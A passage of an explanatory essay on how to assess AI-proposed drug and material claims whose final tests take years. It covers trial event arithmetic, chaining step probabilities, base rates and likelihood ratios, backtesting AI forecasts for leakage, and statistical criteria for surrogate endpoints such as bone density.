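# Verifying AI-generated scientific claims when the decisive test takes years

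## Why the decisive test takes years

Verifying a scientific claim means collecting evidence that would probably look different if the claim were false. How long this takes depends on the claim. If an AI system writes a mathematical proof in a formal language, a computer can check every step, often on the same day. If it proposes a drug or a material, somebody has to make it, use it and watch what happens, and the result that matters may be decades away. Doctors and engineers faced this difficulty long before AI. Doctors judge many drugs by early measurements, and engineers heat and soak materials to age them quickly, but these shortcuts have sometimes badly misled them.

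An AI system might claim that a certain pill delays the diseases of old age, or that a certain coating will protect steel outdoors for thirty years. Either claim may be true, and the system may give pages of good reasons for it.

### What would settle the two claims

People ultimately care about the final outcome. For a smoke alarm, that is whether people get out of burning houses alive, and the alarm's loudness matters only because it helps them do so. For the coating, it is whether steel rusts in service, and for the pill, it is illness, disability and death.

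To settle the claim about the coating, engineers would leave coated panels outdoors for thirty years. They would need many panels at several sites, because weather and workmanship vary. The damage builds slowly, so a coating that will crack in year 12 and one that will last until year 40 may both look perfect in year 3. Accelerated ageing tests use heat, light, moisture or load to bring on the damage in weeks, but someone still has to show that the laboratory damage matches what happens outdoors.

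The pill needs a randomised trial, in which chance decides who gets the treatment. A gardener could test a fertiliser this way by tossing a coin for each tomato plant and feeding only those that get heads. Without the coin, the gardener might feed the healthiest plants and then credit the fertiliser. Something similar may have happened with metformin, a cheap diabetes drug that many researchers hope will slow ageing. Patients who start on it have died at lower rates than patients on another class of diabetes drug and, in some studies, than healthy people. An August 2026 review, *Geroprotective Effects of Drugs Modulating Metabolic Pathways*, reports these findings but warns against treating them as proof, since people who take metformin may differ in other ways from people who don't.

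A trial of the pill is slow for much the same reason as the test of the coating. Cummings and Kritchevsky (2022) point out in *Endpoints for geroscience clinical trials* that some diseases develop silently for a long time before anyone can diagnose them, so even a successful treatment might show no benefit for years. (Geroscience is the attempt to treat many diseases at once by acting on ageing.) New cases of any one disease are also uncommon in a given year, and a realistic drug prevents only some of them.

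### The arithmetic of the TAME trial

The TAME trial (Targeting Aging with Metformin) is a detailed plan for testing such a pill. Rolland, Sierra and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges in developing Geroscience trials*, describe a six-year randomised trial at 14 US research institutes that would enrol 3,000 people aged 65 to 80 who either walk slowly or already have an age-related disease. The researchers would record how long each person goes before the first event in a composite endpoint, a combined outcome made up of heart attack, stroke, cancer, heart failure, mild cognitive impairment or dementia, and death. Kritchevsky, Zamora and colleagues (2025) report in *Selecting Appropriate Clinical Trial Endpoints for Geroscience Trials* that the planners estimated 3,000 people, treated and followed for five years, would be enough to detect a 20% reduction in the composite.

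Statisticians begin a design like this with the number of events they need, and only then work out how many people and years will produce them. The usual tool is Schoenfeld's formula, which *Empirical Comparison of Win Ratio and Joint Frailty Models* writes out in full. For two groups of equal size it comes to:

events needed = (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ (0.25 × (ln HR)²)

HR is the hazard ratio, the rate of events in the treated group divided by the rate in the untreated group, so a 20% reduction is an HR of 0.80. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of a false alarm, and the 0.84 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting a real effect (80% power). For an HR of 0.80, a trial needs about 630 events. A table in *An approach to trial design and analysis* lists 632 events for 80% power and 845 for 90%.

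For a trial of 3,000 people to record 632 events, about one in five participants must fall ill or die during it. Over five years, that means a little over 5% of the untreated group each year, assuming a steady rate and no dropouts. (TAME's planners may have used other figures.) By the end, about 347 people in the untreated group would have had an event, against 285 on metformin. The case for the drug would rest on that difference of 62 people. Chance alone typically produces a difference of about 22 between two such groups, so 62 stands out, but not by a huge margin.

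After one year, the same trial would show roughly 77 events against 62. A useless drug would produce a gap at least that wide, in either direction, about one time in five. Nobody could therefore tell from the one-year results that the drug was working, even though it would be working exactly as well as in year five.

The number of participants required is roughly the number of events needed divided by the yearly event rate times the number of years. This slightly underestimates the number required, because treated people have fewer events and each person counts only once. The table applies this formula to a five-year trial with 80% power.

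| Reduction in risk | Events needed | People needed if 2% a year have an event | People needed if 6% a year have an event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 248 | 2,480 | 830 |
| 25% | 380 | 3,800 | 1,270 |
| 20% | 632 | 6,320 | 2,110 |
| 10% | 2,830 | 28,300 | 9,430 |

The formula squares the effect size, so a drug half as effective needs a trial more than four times as large. Trial size is inversely proportional to the event rate, which is why TAME uses a composite endpoint. The table's last two columns use an example from *How to Design a Clinical Trial for Aging*, in the newsletter norngroup. If dementia, cancer and cardiovascular disease each strike 2% of people a year, counting all three gives an event rate of about 6% and cuts the trial to a third of the size needed for one disease.

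A drug rarely works equally well on every outcome in the composite, and the weaker effects dilute the stronger ones. The same essay describes a hypothetical drug that cuts cancer by 40%, cardiovascular events by 15%, kidney disease by 10% and dementia by 5%. Its combined effect is only about 13%, and the trial needs some 9,100 people. Rolland and colleagues also warn that a drug could succeed on the composite by preventing one disease and gain an undeserved reputation for slowing ageing.

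How long a trial takes depends heavily on the event rate, as metformin's history shows. *The Diabetes Prevention Program* described a trial of about 3,000 people at high risk of diabetes, split into three groups. The planners expected at least 6.5% of the placebo group to develop the disease each year and wanted to detect a 33% reduction. *Reduction in the incidence of type 2 diabetes* reported that, over an average of 2.8 years, there were 7.8 new cases per 100 people per year on metformin and 11.0 on placebo, a rate 29% lower on metformin.

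Researchers then kept following the same people to see whether the drug also protected their hearts. After a median of 21 years, only 310 participants across all three groups had suffered a first major cardiovascular event, according to U.S. Pharmacist's *Study Reveals Metformin Does Not Diminish Risk for MACE*. The hazard ratio for metformin was 1.03, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.78 to 1.37, so the data fit anything from a 22% reduction to a 37% increase. The investigators had by then offered everyone a lifestyle programme, which made the comparison less clean. Even so, two decades of follow-up could not rule out a benefit as large as the one TAME would look for.

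A long trial also settles only the outcomes it measured. The STAREE trial gave atorvastatin, a cholesterol-lowering drug, or a placebo to nearly 10,000 older adults without known cardiovascular disease (Reshef, *Should adults over 70 take statins?*, 2026). Over a median of 5.9 years, the drug cut major cardiovascular events by 30% (The Medical Letter, *Statins for Primary Prevention in Older Adults*, 2026), but it did not lengthen life free of disability (Deutsches Ärzteblatt, *Atorvastatin-Therapie verlängerte behinderungsfreies Leben im hohen Alter nicht*, 2026). Whether an earlier claim that the pill "keeps old people healthy" was right therefore depends on what "healthy" meant.

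### Evidence that arrives sooner

Until the final outcome is known, reviewers have to rely on other evidence, such as biomarkers, which are measured biological features like blood pressure. Some biomarkers show only that a drug has done something in the body, while others predict who will fall ill.

A surrogate endpoint, or surrogate, is an early measurement that people use in place of the final outcome to judge whether a treatment works. For example, a bone scan can show within a couple of years whether a drug has made bones denser, so doctors don't have to wait for patients to break a hip. According to Cummings and Kritchevsky, typical fracture trials follow 5,000 to 10,000 women for three to five years. They expect that a trial judged on bone density could use a few hundred people over two years.

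Kritchevsky and colleagues state that ageing research has no accepted surrogate yet, and they think one is unlikely to emerge until a randomised trial has shown that some treatment brings a clinical benefit. Researchers therefore need at least one slow trial to find out which quick measurements they can trust. The leading candidates for a surrogate are ageing clocks, which are statistical models that estimate age or risk of death from molecular measurements.

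Reviewers can also ask about mechanism, the chain of causes by which something is supposed to work. Sunscreen prevents burns by absorbing or scattering ultraviolet light before it reaches living skin, and each link in that chain can be tested separately. Replication means that someone else repeats the work and checks whether they get the same result, because a result that only the original researcher can get is weak evidence.

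### What AI changes

Researchers disagree about how far AI can shorten trials, but a trial like TAME must still wait for several hundred people to fall ill or die, whether a chemist or a computer proposed the pill. AI's clearest effect is to increase the number of claims.

There will be many more candidate pills, and testing a hundred of them in separate trials the size of TAME would require 300,000 volunteers. TAME would test one cheap drug that doctors have prescribed for more than sixty years, and it has not started. The organisers' page, the American Federation for Aging Research's *The TAME Trial*, still lists donors among the things the trial needs.

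The claims will also be well argued. An expert used to need weeks to write a careful case for a new drug, and that effort was a weak sign that somebody had thought about it. A language model can write an equally polished case for a good drug candidate or a bad one, so a reviewer can now infer very little from the polish.

Polling several AI systems doesn't help much, because systems that learned from the same literature tend to repeat its mistakes. If the observational studies of metformin are biased, ten models trained on them may agree that the drug prolongs life, but their agreement adds almost no evidence beyond the studies themselves. Using AI to search for compounds that lower an ageing clock poses a different problem, because some of the compounds it finds may lower the clock without improving health.

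In *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) examined what developers had released for others to inspect from 24 working AI systems that carry out one or more stages of research, from proposing ideas to writing the paper. Developers had published code for 83% of the systems, but had released the random seeds or execution logs that a reviewer needs to reproduce a run for only 38%. They reported any check that the system's ideas were new for the same share. The researchers call this the verification gap.

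Nine of the systems ran in a closed loop, choosing their next step from the last result without a human. In seven of them the loop was a mechanical re-run, and in another the developers claimed validation without an outside check. Only one, which predates language-model agents, had its results validated externally within the loop. Having a model check its own results is a poor substitute for external validation. Ding and colleagues cite ChemCrow's developers, who built the chemistry agent in 2023 and found that GPT-4 could not reliably tell correct results from flawed ones.

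The sample is small, and the survey treats its rates as indicative, partly because its two coders agreed less often about novelty checks than about released files. But it mostly covers AI systems doing research on AI, which is about as easy to check as research gets because an experiment is a computer program that anyone with the files can run again. For the pill, a complete set of code and logs would show how the system arrived at its candidate, but not whether the pill delays heart attacks.

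Nobody can run a six-year trial on every candidate or test every coating outdoors until the 2050s. Patients, funders, regulators and builders will have to decide sooner, using biomarkers, laboratory tests, arguments about mechanism and whatever replications exist. They will have to judge how much confidence each kind of evidence justifies without knowing the final outcome.

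## Breaking the claim into steps and setting starting odds

"This drug slows ageing" is several claims in one, and a reviewer can test some of them within weeks. Suppose an AI system proposes a pill that blocks a protein involved in chronic inflammation. For the pill to slow ageing, enough of it has to reach the protein, blocking the protein has to reduce inflammation, and inflammation has to contribute to age-related decline. The benefit also has to last for years and outweigh any side effects.

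| Step | Quick test that could refute it | Rough time |
|---|---|---|
| The pill reaches the protein | Dose a few volunteers and see whether their blood levels reach the concentration that blocked the protein in cells | Days |
| Blocking the protein reduces inflammation | Measure inflammatory proteins in volunteers' blood before and after treatment | Weeks |
| Inflammation drives decline | Check the health records of people whose genes make the protein less active | Weeks, if the data exist |
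| The benefit lasts | Keep treating and measure again, in case the body adapts | Six months to a year |
| Harms don't cancel the benefit | Look for infections and organ damage in animals, then in volunteers | Months, longer for rare harms |

These tests can rule out a step but can't prove it, so it makes sense to start with the ones that take few resources and that the step has a good chance of failing.

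IntuitionLabs' *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* (2026) describes AI-designed drugs that failed at different steps. Exscientia stopped a cancer trial because it doubted it could find a dose that was both safe and effective. Verge Genomics gave patients a drug for motor neurone disease, and a blood marker rose when it should have fallen. BenevolentAI's eczema treatment met its safety goal in a trial of 91 adults but missed its goals for itch and inflammation. Schrödinger halted a cancer drug after two treatment-related deaths.

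### Multiplying the steps

If each of the five steps has an 80% chance of holding, the chance that all five hold is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so the claim is probably false even though each step is likely.

This multiplication is correct only if each 80% is the chance that a step holds given that all the earlier steps hold. People usually estimate the steps separately, which can make the answer far off. Suppose one strain of mice supplied all the evidence that the protein controls inflammation and all the evidence that inflammation drives decline. Both steps hold if those mice resemble people and fail if they don't. The two steps then count as one, and the whole chain has a 41% chance of holding. If all five steps held or failed together, the chance would be 80%.

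Dependence between steps can also lower the chance that they all hold. A higher dose makes the pill more likely to reduce inflammation but also to leave people vulnerable to infection, which makes another step less likely to hold. If five steps each have an 80% chance of holding, the chance that all five hold could be anywhere from 0% to 80%.

A reviewer can also make any claim look hopeless by splitting it into enough steps, since ten steps at 80% each multiply to about 11%. And the steps cover only the explanation the AI gave. Some drugs help for reasons nobody predicted, so the pill might work even if that explanation is wrong.

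In practice, some steps are weaker than others. *Is machine learning taking over drug discovery?* attributes 40–50% of drug failures to lack of efficacy, 30% to toxicity or side effects, and 10–15% to how the body absorbs and clears the drug. Greka (2026) argues in *Building the Drug Discovery Engine of the Future with AI-Empowered Nodal Biology* that the hardest part is choosing the right target, the molecule in the body that a drug acts on. More realistic odds for the pill might be 95% that it reaches the protein, 80% that this reduces inflammation, 30% that inflammation drives decline, 70% that the benefit lasts and 80% that the harms are tolerable, which multiply to 13%.

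### Choosing a base rate

Those percentages are all guesses, so it helps to compare them with a base rate, the share of similar past claims that turned out to be true. About one in ten drugs that enter human trials succeeds. *Diffusion Models at the Drug Discovery Frontier* puts the figure at 7.9%, Teslo's *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* at about 10%, and Greka at 13%. For cancer drugs, *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* puts it at less than 5%.

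The starting odds depend heavily on the comparison class, the set of past claims that the reviewer counts as similar. Osteoporosis drugs succeed in 83.7% of phase III trials, the large late trials that regulators rely on for approval, compared with 57.8% for drugs across all diseases. Teslo credits the difference to a good animal model. Rats whose ovaries have been removed lose bone much as women do after menopause, and their response to a drug reliably predicts the human response.

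An 83.7% chance is too high for a brand-new osteoporosis molecule because that figure applies to drugs in phase III, which have already passed two earlier phases. Most drugs don't get that far. A good comparison class matches the claim's stage of testing, the kind of evidence behind it and the predicted outcome, and it contains enough cases to calculate a success rate.

No reference class fits the anti-inflammatory pill well. No trial has yet shown that a drug slows ageing in people, so the closest class has no successes, and a reviewer has to use the success rate of drugs for chronic diseases instead. The one-in-ten figure is the share of drugs entering human trials that are later approved, usually for a single disease. Slowing ageing is a bigger claim, and most candidate molecules never reach a human trial. Starting odds of 1 to 9, or 10%, are therefore generous.

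### How AI-discovered drugs have done so far

Drugs discovered with AI have a short track record of their own. *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine* gives the counts behind the best-known analysis, which Jayatunga and colleagues published in 2024. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute’s Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, gives a newer figure for AI-enabled drugs at small biotech companies over the latest three years.

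| Phase | AI-discovered drugs, 2024 analysis | AI-enabled drugs, 2026 report | Industry as a whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 21 of 24 (88%) | 75% | 40–65% |
| II | 4 of 10 (40%) | On par with similar companies | 29–40%, depending on the source |
| III | No rate reported | Too few to analyse | 57.8% |

Phase I mainly tests whether a molecule is safe and how the body handles it, while phase II tests whether hitting the target helps patients. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* infers that AI is good at producing safe molecules that the body handles well, but has not yet made choosing a target less risky. This matches Greka's view of where the difficulty lies.

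AI may not account for all of the phase I advantage. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* cites Bender and colleagues' objection that most AI programmes work on established biology, where safety problems are rarer. Whether the 40% success rate in phase II is an improvement depends on the baseline. Several reviews call it ordinary, but BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise* reports that the data firm PitchBook compared it with an industry average of 29% and counted it as an improvement. *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* adds that companies use the label "AI-discovered" loosely and supplied much of the data themselves.

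The phase II rate also rests on only four successes in ten, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 12% to 74%. Multiplying the 2024 rates by the ordinary phase III rate suggests that about 20% of AI-discovered drugs would pass all three phases, twice the usual share. If the true phase II rate were 12%, only 6% would. IntuitionLabs found no AI-discovered drug with full approval from the US Food and Drug Administration by July 2026, though Generate:Biomedicines had an asthma antibody in phase III. Until phase III results are available, there is little reason to give AI-discovered drugs better starting odds than other drugs.

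### Updating the odds

Each new piece of evidence changes the odds by a simple rule:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose an experiment on old mice would give a positive result 60% of the time if the pill slows ageing, and 20% of the time if it doesn't. A positive result then has a likelihood ratio of 3. It turns odds of 1 to 9 into 3 to 9, which is a 25% chance.

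A second, independent result of the same strength turns odds of 3 to 9 into 9 to 9, or 50%. But if another team reanalyses the blood samples from the first experiment and gets the same answer, the odds stay at 3 to 9. The team would have got that answer whether or not the pill works, so the likelihood ratio is 1. Many cases fall in between. A new experiment that uses the same mouse strain and the same supplier might have a ratio of 1.5, which gives 33%.

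A negative result also changes the odds. The mouse experiment would fail 40% of the time if the claim is true and 80% of the time if it is false. The ratio is 0.5, so a failure lowers the chance that the claim is true from 10% to about 5%.

Teslo's figures imply that passing phases I and II raises a drug's chance of success from 10% to about 58%. That is a likelihood ratio of roughly 12, so a ratio of 3 is modest.

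Reviewers can easily count the same evidence twice. A reviewer who starts from the 83.7% rate for osteoporosis drugs can't then raise the odds because a drug worked in rats, since nearly every drug in that class did. Reviewers can also easily overstate the evidence by using the ratio for a single planned experiment when the AI has picked the best of a thousand results. False claims produce impressive results far more often when the best result is picked from so many.

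### Testing the AI's own forecasts

The AI's own confidence is also evidence, and its likelihood ratio depends on the system's track record. A reviewer can measure that record by backtesting, which means asking the system to forecast past events it has not seen. For drugs, the natural choice is trials that finished after the system's training data ends. The reviewer asks for a probability for each trial and compares these with the results.

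A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the trials it gives a 70% chance succeed. If only half of them succeed, it takes around 45 such forecasts to have a good chance of noticing. Calibration isn't enough, because if about 10% of new drugs succeed, a system that gives every drug a 10% chance is well calibrated but no use for choosing between them. The Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast and result, penalises both faults, and lower is better. For a trial that fails, a 90% forecast of success scores 0.81 and a 50% forecast scores 0.25.

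The hard part is making sure that the system hasn't seen the answers. In *CT Open*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) built a forecasting contest that uses only trials with no public results before the deadline. They searched the web and medical databases for earlier mentions, then checked 50 trials by hand, spending up to four hours on each. They cleared 49 and dropped the other after finding a blurry photograph of a conference poster about it in a 2024 LinkedIn post.

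Leaks can also come from the documents a system looks up. Siu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Forecast It, or Already Know It?*, asked six freely downloadable language models which targets would enter a first trial for a given disease the next year. They scored each model by how often it ranked a target that did enter a trial above one that didn't, so guessing scores 0.50. On events after its training data ended, one model scored 0.72 unaided, 0.73 with evidence available at the time, and 0.94 with an up-to-date database. The database usually contained a record of the trial the model was supposed to predict. Counting each target's past trials in the same field scored 0.75.

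Another check is to plot the system's accuracy by date. A sudden drop where the training data ends suggests that the system had memorized the earlier answers. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) reports such a drop for GPT-5.5 exactly at its documented cutoff.

Comparing scores on two sets of questions is less reliable. Wang and colleagues deliberately tested Claude Opus 4.5 on trials that might have been in its training data. It scored 80% on whether trials met their goals, and 58% on a later set it could not have seen. But GPT-5, which they did not flag as contaminated, fell from 78% to 58%, so most of Opus's drop may have had another cause, such as harder questions.

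### What the backtests found

AI systems do better than chance at predicting trial results they haven't seen, but not by a wide margin. The clearest questions in Wang and colleagues' contest asked whether a drug would beat the comparison group on a stated measure. Claude Opus 4.5, with access to the results of similar past trials, scored 74% on these, where guessing scores 50%. GPT-5 scored 58% at predicting whether a trial would meet its goal, while a small neural network that used basic facts such as the trial's phase and size scored 68%.

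If a system is right about 74% of successes and 74% of failures, its "yes" has a likelihood ratio of 0.74 ÷ 0.26, or nearly 3. That would raise the pill's probability from 10% to about 24%. At 58% accuracy, the ratio is 1.4 and the probability rises to only 13%. These figures are for trials that other people designed, and a system may judge its own proposals less accurately.

Predicting laboratory results has proved harder. In *SciPredict*, Sehwag, Lau and colleagues (2026) collected 405 questions from physics, chemistry and biology experiments published after March 2025. Language models answered 14–26% correctly and human experts about 20%. The experts' accuracy rose from about 5% on the questions they called least predictable to about 80% on those they called most predictable, while the models scored about 20% however confident they were. The models' confidence was therefore almost no help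 in deciding which experiments to skip.

In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested six models with questions based on 4,760 real advances. When asked which of four technical approaches would lead to an advance, GPT-5.4 was right 79% of the time on events after its training data ended. When asked whether a particular result would appear by a given date, it was right 49% of the time, no better than chance. Some of the false options were close variants of real findings, which made the test hard. Still, the gap is a good reason not to treat a convincing account of the pill's mechanism as a sign that the pill works.

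Another difficulty is that language models seldom suggest that something has no effect. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, gave 26 models the research questions behind recent papers and asked them for hypotheses. They then asked the papers' authors to rate the hypotheses for novelty, feasibility, probability of being true and whether they would adopt them, and 6,749 did so. Human researchers rarely propose that A has no effect on B, and every model did so even less often, probably because journals publish few such findings for models to learn from.

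Bao and colleagues also asked AI systems to rate the hypotheses. The ratings clustered above the middle of the scale, and their correlation with the scientists' ratings never exceeded 0.35. A model the team trained on the scientists' judgments did better. In 67% of pairs, it picked the hypothesis that biologists thought more probable. But this measures agreement with experts, who also favoured ideas that resembled their own, and nobody ran the experiments to see which hypotheses were true.

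An AI that endorses almost everything gives a reviewer little information. If it approves 90% of true claims and 80% of false ones, its approval has a likelihood ratio of only 1.1. But an AI's tendency to approve claims depends on how people ask. When Wu and colleagues asked yes-or-no questions, GPT-5.4 leaned towards yes, but most of the other models leaned towards no. A backtest should therefore include plenty of failed drugs and word the question the same way each time.

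### From months to decades

These studies used models from early 2026 or earlier, and AI forecasting has improved quickly. The forecasting platform Metaculus compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots on questions from May to August 2026 (Ben Wilson, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, December 2026). The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. The gap was similarly small in spring 2026 but had been 20 points a year earlier. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reaches a similar conclusion about another contest, in which the human forecasters have exceptional records.

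Part of that success may not transfer to new drugs. ForecastBench shows forecasters a market price for some questions, and *The copier line* calculates that none of its 527 forecasters demonstrably beat that price. A drug newly invented by an AI has no market price for forecasters to use.

Time is a bigger obstacle, because a forecasting habit that produces an excellent short-term record can fail over a decade. If a situation has a 2% chance of changing in any three months, someone who always predicts "no change" will be right 98% of the time on three-month questions but only 45% of the time on ten-year ones. Wu and colleagues leave open whether their results extend to long-term research.

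Testing this directly would take about 45 ten-year forecasts at a single confidence level, and ten years of waiting. Researchers could partly check it by scoring the same system at three months, one year and two years to see how fast its accuracy falls. They could also train a model only on text written before 2010 and ask it about drugs that were new then. Siu and colleagues plan a shorter version of this, training models only on events before each decision. But a model that has read nothing after 2010 would be weaker than current ones, so it might make different mistakes.

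In the meantime, a reviewer can ask the AI to forecast the early steps in its chain. It might give a 70% chance that the pill lowers a named inflammatory protein by a fifth within twelve weeks, and the result would come soon enough to count towards its record. The AI has no such record for its forecast that people on the pill will live longer, so that forecast should barely change the odds.

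## When an early measurement can stand in for the final outcome

A biomarker can predict an outcome without causing it, so changing the biomarker may not change the outcome. Older people who own a walking stick break more hips than those who don't, because people with poor balance buy sticks, but taking the sticks away wouldn't prevent any fractures. Similarly, if people with high levels of an inflammatory protein die younger, the protein may be harming them, or a hidden illness may be both raising the protein and killing them. In the second case, a pill that lowers the protein will improve the blood test but won't help them live longer.

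A biomarker can serve as a surrogate for the final outcome only if the size of its response to a treatment predicts how much the treatment changes that outcome. Checking this takes trials that measured both. Researchers can show that a biomarker predicts illness by measuring a few thousand people once and waiting to see who falls ill. They can show that it responds to treatment with a trial lasting a few weeks, but neither result establishes that it is a surrogate. Yin, Liu and colleagues (2016), in *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities*, call it a common misunderstanding that a strong association is enough. Even when a surrogate and an outcome are perfectly correlated, a treatment can improve one and worsen the other.

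### The Prentice criterion

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a strict test. Once a doctor knows a patient's surrogate value, learning which treatment the patient had should reveal nothing more about the outcome. With T for treatment, S for surrogate and Y for final outcome, the criterion is:

P(Y | S, T) = P(Y | S)

Statisticians also write this as Y ⊥ T | S, meaning that Y is independent of T given S. For a drug that prevents strokes only by lowering blood pressure, the criterion means that a patient whose pressure is 130 on the drug has the same risk of stroke as an untreated patient at 130. If the treated patient's risk is lower, the drug may also be helping in some other way, and if it is higher, the drug may be doing some separate harm.

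Roberts, Elliott and Taylor (2022), in *Surrogacy Validation for Time-to-Event Outcomes with Illness-Death Frailty Models*, describe the usual way to check whether an early measurement, called a surrogate, can stand in for the final outcome. Statisticians fit one regression that predicts the outcome from the treatment and another that also includes the surrogate. If the surrogate captures the treatment's whole effect on the outcome, adding it shrinks the treatment's coefficient to zero.

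It is hard to show that a treatment has no effect left after adjusting for the surrogate. In a trial of 6,000 people, a fall in risk from 10% to 8% has a margin of error of about 1.4 percentage points either way. If adjusting for the surrogate shrinks the estimated benefit from 2 points to 0.2, the margin of error is still about as wide, so as much as 1.6 points of the benefit could come from effects the surrogate doesn't capture.

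The comparison also isn't quite fair, because randomisation makes the two groups alike at the start, but the criterion compares people who ended up with the same surrogate value. A treated patient at 130 may have spent years at 150, while an untreated patient at 130 may never have been higher. This is why Roberts and colleagues describe the criterion as a test of correlation, not of cause.

Bone density does not meet Prentice's strict criterion, which requires an early measurement to explain 100% of a treatment's effect on the final outcome. *Treatment-related changes in bone mineral density as a surrogate biomarker* (Black, Bauer and colleagues, 2020) pooled individual records from 23 osteoporosis trials with 91,779 participants. Gains in hip density explained 44–67% of the drugs' effect on fractures. Noisy scans could account for part of the shortfall, but the drugs may also strengthen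 bone in ways that scans don't measure.

### Principal surrogacy

In 2002 Constantine Frangakis and Donald Rubin proposed a criterion that avoids the unfair comparison by grouping patients according to what their surrogate would be both with the treatment and without it. *Principal causal effect identification and surrogate endpoint evaluation by multiple trials* (Jiang, Ding and Geng, 2015) applies the idea to colon cancer, where the surrogate is being alive and free of cancer after three years and the final outcome is being alive after five. There are four groups of patients: those who would reach the three-year mark with or without the treatment, those who would reach it only with the treatment, those who would reach it only without the treatment, and those who would not reach it either way.

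A three-year result is a principal surrogate for survival only if the treatment has no average effect on survival among patients whose three-year result it wouldn't change. This requirement is called causal necessity. Later researchers added causal sufficiency, which requires the treatment to affect survival among patients whose three-year result it would change.

Nobody can observe the same patient both with and without the treatment, so we can't tell which group a patient belongs to. A treated patient who stays free of cancer might have done so without the treatment. To estimate how each group responds, Jiang and colleagues combined ten trials and used the differences in their mix of patients. This required assuming that each group responds the same way in every trial, which they acknowledge may be impossible to test directly. On that assumption, the three-year measure met both requirements.

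A treatment can still harm some patients when its surrogate meets these criteria. *On the Individual Surrogate Paradox* (Ma, Yin and colleagues, 2017) gives two examples, one satisfying Prentice's criterion and the other the principal surrogate criterion. In both, the treatment worsens nobody's surrogate and a better surrogate harms nobody, yet the treatment worsens the final outcome for 23.5% of people. In the Prentice example, the treatment still improves the average outcome by three percentage points.

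### The surrogate paradox

A treatment can also make the average patient worse off even though it improves a surrogate linked to better outcomes. This is called the surrogate paradox. Suppose 10% of untreated patients have a heart attack within five years. A drug prevents two heart attacks per hundred patients by lowering blood pressure, but causes three by making blood clot more easily. The risk with the drug is 10 − 2 + 3 = 11%. A prediction based only on blood pressure would include the two-point benefit but miss the three-point harm.

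The paradox can occur even when a drug affects the outcome only through the surrogate. Yin and colleagues give an invented example, first published by Chen and colleagues, of a drug for irregular heartbeat. Among a fragile 30% of patients, 98% survive if their heartbeat is regular and none survive if it isn't. Nearly all of the other 70% survive either way.

| | Fragile patients (30%) | Other patients (70%) | Everyone |
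|---|---|---|---|
| Regular heartbeat, untreated | 98% | 2% | 31% |
| Regular heartbeat, treated | 79% | 99% | 93% |
| Survive, untreated | 96% | 98% | 97.4% |
| Survive, treated | 77% | 99% | 92.5% |

A regular heartbeat raises survival by 30 percentage points on average, and the drug raises the share of patients with a regular heartbeat by 62 percentage points. Multiplying the two figures would predict a gain in survival of about 19 points, but survival falls by 5. This happens because the patients whose heartbeat the drug steadies barely needed the help, while the drug disrupts the heartbeat of some patients who needed a regular one.

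Yin and colleagues derive a condition that rules out the paradox for drugs that act only through the surrogate. The surrogate's average effect on the outcome must exceed a threshold. In this example, the threshold is the share of treated patients whose heartbeat stays irregular (7%) plus the share of untreated patients who have a regular heartbeat and survive (30%). The effect is 30 points, below the threshold of 37, so the paradox remains possible. But to apply the condition, a reviewer must know how much changing the surrogate changes the outcome, which is usually unknown for a new biomarker.

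### Comparing many trials

Another approach is to look at the surrogate's record. The trial-level association is how well an intervention's effect on the surrogate predicts its effect on the final outcome, judged across many trials. Statisticians measure it in six steps:

1. For each trial, calculate the drug's effect on the surrogate, such as the extra percentage gain in bone density compared with placebo. This goes on the horizontal axis.
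2. Calculate the drug's effect on the outcome, such as the relative risk of fracture, and plot its logarithm on the vertical axis. The logarithm puts a halving and a doubling of risk equally far from no effect.
3. Fit a straight line, giving more weight to trials that measured the effect on the outcome more precisely.
4. Read off R², the share of the variation in the trials' effects on the outcome that the line accounts for. It is 1 if every trial sits on the line and 0 if the line is useless.
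5. Draw the 95% prediction interval, the band in which a new trial's result should fall 95% of the time.
6. Find where the unfavourable edge of the band crosses a relative risk of 1, which means no effect. The effect on the surrogate at that point is the surrogate threshold effect, the smallest one that predicts some benefit with the stated confidence.

For example, suppose the fitted line is ln(relative risk) = −0.05 − 0.10 × density gain, and the band extends 0.25 either side. The unfavourable edge reaches zero at a gain of 2%, because −0.05 − 0.10 × 2 + 0.25 = 0. At that gain, the best estimate of relative risk is 0.78, and the band runs from 0.61 to 1.00. A drug with a gain of only 1% would probably still reduce fractures, by about 14%, but the band would extend to an 11% increase.

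### The osteoporosis trials

The SABRE project (Study to Advance Bone Mineral Density as a Regulatory Endpoint) applied this method to osteoporosis drugs. It collected data from 52 trials with more than 160,000 patients, according to the University of Sheffield's *Breakthrough set to accelerate osteoporosis drug development*. *The relationship between treatment-related changes in total hip BMD* (Vilaca, Schini and colleagues, 2024) used the 22 placebo-controlled trials that recorded both hip bone density and fractures, with 122,235 participants. The two-year results come from fewer trials because some did not scan people at two years.

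| Fracture type | Trials | Participants | People with fractures | R² (95% confidence interval) | Threshold: extra gain in hip density at 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spine (vertebral) | 14 | 70,447 | 4,402 | 0.73 (0.33–0.84) | 1.43% |
| Hip | 14 | 80,502 | 837 | 0.41 (0.02–0.65) | 3.07% |
| Non-vertebral | 15 | 81,496 | 6,440 | 0.53 (0.11–0.72) | 2.13% |
| All clinical | 15 | 81,496 | 7,353 | 0.71 (0.32–0.83) | 2.04% |
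| All | 15 | 81,497 | 10,459 | 0.66 (0.25–0.80) | 1.83% |

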